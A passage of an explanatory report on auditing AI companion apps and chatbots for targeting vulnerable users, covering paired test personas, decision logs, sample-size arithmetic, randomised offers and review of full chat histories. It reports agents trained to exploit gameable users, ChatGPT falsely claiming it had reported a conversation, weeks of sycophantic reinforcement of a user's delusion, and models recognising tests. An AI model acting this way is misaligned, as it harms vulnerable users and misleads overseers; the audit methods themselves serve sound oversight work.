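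The three weeks of history give the audit a chance to detect targeting that depends on memory. The audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues couldn't have detected it, because each test started afresh. An audit's findings also depend on which characters the auditor simulates. An auditor who simulated only confident people would have found very little wrong with the model that Williams and colleagues trained to target gameable users.

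If both members of every pair write at the same hour, the auditor can't detect an agent that uses the hour as a stand-in for loneliness. The auditor also needs pairs whose members send the same message at different times of day, and pairs that test any other likely proxy.

Researchers, journalists, consumer groups and regulators can all run this audit without the company's cooperation, although the company may block accounts it recognises as fake. Auditors need access to the product that ordinary people use. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit Technical Brief* (2026) describes an audit that tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through both the chat window and the API, the technical interface that other software uses. It tested Meta AI only through the chat window because Meta offered no public API at the time. The API is convenient for running thousands of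 tests, but it may leave out the company's own instructions and filters, as well as the app's stored memories, notifications and upgrade offers.

Models also often recognise tests, as the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, which favours evidence from real use.

### Decision logs

The company's records can provide that evidence. A useful log would record, for every decision point, the time, the options, the action the agent chose and the memories it retrieved. It must include decision points where the agent made no offer, because an auditor can learn little from a list of 3,000 offers to distressed users without knowing how many other chances the agent had to make one.

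The log also needs a measure of the user's state. If the app doesn't estimate mood, an auditor could have people or a separate model label the user's mood in a sample of conversations. The labellers should not see whether an offer followed, since knowing this might influence their judgement. The auditor could then compare the share of low-mood moments that led to an offer with the share of calm moments that did.

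OpenAI suggested a similar record in its 2025 Model Spec. When an agent carries out a task such as booking a trip, the platform should record the limits the user has agreed to, including which tools the agent can use, how much it can spend and when it must stop. This is partly to make auditing easier. A user of a companion app could set limits in the same way, such as no offers after 10 p.m., and an auditor could search the log for violations.

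An agent's explanation of its actions can't replace a log, because the explanation can be false. In one case that Adler studied, described in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), ChatGPT told a distressed user that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI and that staff would review it. Adler explains that ChatGPT could not send such a report or see whether OpenAI's systems had flagged the conversation, and OpenAI confirmed this to him.

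Company staff can analyse the logs at any time, but an outside auditor or regulator needs the company's agreement or a legal power to demand them. Whoever analyses the logs should also check that they are complete, for instance by comparing them with the messages on volunteers' phones.

### How many decisions an audit needs

Suppose an agent makes an offer at 30% of low moments and 20% of calm ones. The number of decisions that an auditor needs from each state is approximately

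*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two offer rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 0.30 and 0.20, *n* is about 290, so a small team could collect enough data in a few days.

Suppose instead that the agent treats only 2% of users this way and makes offers to everyone else 20% of the time, whatever their mood. Across all users, the offer rate at low moments is then 20.2%, and the gap is 0.2 percentage points. Because *n* depends on the square of the gap, the auditor needs about 630,000 decisions from each state. This scenario is realistic, since Williams and colleagues' model learned to target gameable users even when they made up only 2% of the total.

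The most fragile users may be rarer still. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* discusses OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people out of 800 million. If an agent changed its offers only for a group of that size, an audit of all users together would need hundreds of millions of decisions:

| Whom the agent targets | How the auditor compares offers | Offer rates, low and calm | Decisions needed from each state |
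|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All users together | 30% and 20% | 290 |
| 2% of users | All users together | 20.2% and 20% | 630,000 |
| 0.07% of users | All users together | 20.007% and 20% | 510 million |
| 2% of users | Within each of 50 equal subgroups | 30% and 20% in one subgroup | 630 per subgroup |

The last row shows the benefit of looking within subgroups. It uses a stricter significance level of 0.1%, because an auditor who runs 50 tests at 5% would expect two or three false alarms. Even so, the whole audit would need about 63,000 decisions, compared with 1.26 million for the pooled audit.

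That row assumes one of the auditor's subgroups contains all of the targeted users and nobody else. If only half the people in the relevant subgroup were targets, the gap would shrink to 5 points and the audit would need about 2,400 decisions from each state in every subgroup. Auditors should therefore choose subgroups that an agent might have discovered, such as people who have bought late at night, mentioned living alone or recently started using the app much more. Grouping users only by age and gender would probably miss these people.

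An agent with memory may also treat one person in a way that doesn't show up in any subgroup. If it made a user offers on 30% of her low evenings and 20% of her calm ones, detecting the gap would take 290 low evenings, or nearly three years of data if she had two a week. If the rates were 60% and 20%, about 20 evenings of each kind would be enough, which would take ten weeks.

Testing each user separately creates many false alarms. Among a million users whom the agent treats fairly, a test at the 5% significance level would flag about 50,000 by chance. Repeating the test on new data from those users would leave about 2,500, and the auditor could then read a sample of their conversations.

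All of these figures are based on the assumption that decisions are independent. Several offers to one person on one evening provide much less information than the same number of offers to different people, so real audits would need larger samples. The main conclusion would still hold, because an agent can look fair on average while exploiting a small group. A pooled average alone can't rule this out, so audits also have to check subgroups and individuals.

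### Randomising a small share of decisions

Logs can show that an agent makes more offers to lonely users, but not whether loneliness makes those users more likely to accept. To find out, a company could permanently randomise a small share of its agent's decisions, much as researchers do temporarily in a micro-randomised trial.

The safest version of the audit would only delay or cancel offers, so that it never caused an extra offer on a bad evening. Separate software would delay a random 1% of the agent's offers, moving each to a randomly chosen conversation with the user over the following week. The agent should not be able to predict which offers the software will delay. The auditor would then compare offers made at the agent's chosen time with the delayed ones, looking at the share of people who accepted and the share of buyers who asked for a refund.

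If users accept 6% of offers made at the agent's chosen time and 5% of those made at a random time, about 3,800 delayed offers would be enough to detect the difference. An experiment with equal groups would need more delayed offers because it would lack the very large comparison group that the other 99% of offers provide. An app that makes 400,000 offers a month would reach 3,800 delayed offers within that time, though detecting an effect limited to a few users would again require an analysis by subgroup.

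Higher acceptance at the agent's chosen time would not prove exploitation. A user who has just mentioned that typing is tiring may accept voice calls because the offer is relevant, and a delayed offer would be less relevant. Higher acceptance together with more refunds would be stronger evidence of exploitation.

The randomisation should be permanent, because a one-off test before release would miss any targeting that appears after an update.

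Only the company can randomise its agent's decisions, but a regulator could require it to do so and to give the data to independent analysts. Ideally, the company's sales team would never see that data, because it would show when each kind of user is easiest to sell to. Users should also know that the app randomises some decisions, even if they don't know which ones.

### Reading whole conversation histories

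Some harm builds up over weeks and is hard to find by counting offers. Morrin et al. (2026) argue that mental health risks from chatbots develop over time and that tests should reflect this. An auditor can look for this kind of harm by reading one user's full chat history.

Adler did this for Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner. In May 2025, ChatGPT convinced Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation took 300 hours and ran to more than a million words (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). Brooks stopped believing these claims after about three weeks, with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini, and later gave Adler permission to analyse the transcripts.

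Adler applied a set of classifiers, which automatically label each message for signs of a problem. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that OpenAI had developed them with MIT and released them publicly. In a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labeled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique.

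Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but had not connected them to its safety process. It is unclear whether OpenAI was running them on conversations at the time, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, and the company had not committed to using them. OpenAI responded that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

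OpenAI's support staff missed the problem too. When Brooks wrote to them about severe psychological harm, they told him how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. Memory controls are useful, but they didn't address his complaint.

Adler's analysis is good evidence that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion for weeks while nobody intervenes. It doesn't show state-dependent targeting, since ChatGPT seems to have agreed with Brooks almost all the time. To look for targeting, an auditor could compare ChatGPT's messages after Brooks expressed doubt or tried to stop with its messages at other times. If the flattery increased when he was about to leave, that would suggest ChatGPT was responding to his state. The auditor would also need to know how often the same classifiers flag ordinary conversations.

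Automatic labelling makes larger reviews possible. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They defined 28 codes, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model apply them to every message. The model agreed with human labels almost as well as the humans agreed with each other (0.57 and 0.61 on similar scales, where 1 is perfect).

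More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues point out that such messages could either cause heavy use or result from it. Many participants came from a support group, and the study had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it can't show how common these patterns are. The model also labelled each message using only the three previous messages as context. A remark that seems harmless in that context might look different to someone who knew what the user had confided a month earlier.

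*Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes using a language model to review the whole conversation after each message from either side, looking for signs of a one-sided emotional bond. The model could raise an alarm while the conversation is still going on. The test used only 30 artificial dialogues, far too few to show how many false alarms the model would raise among millions of real users.

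Users can start a review of this kind by downloading their history and giving it to a researcher, as Brooks did. But people who donate their conversations have usually realised that something went wrong, so donations will miss those who have not. A company could search every user's history for similar patterns, but this would mean reading very private material, and outsiders would learn only what the company chose to publish. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to release findings that reflect well on them. An outside auditor should therefore choose which histories to examine, with the users' consent and names removed, instead of accepting a sample from the company.
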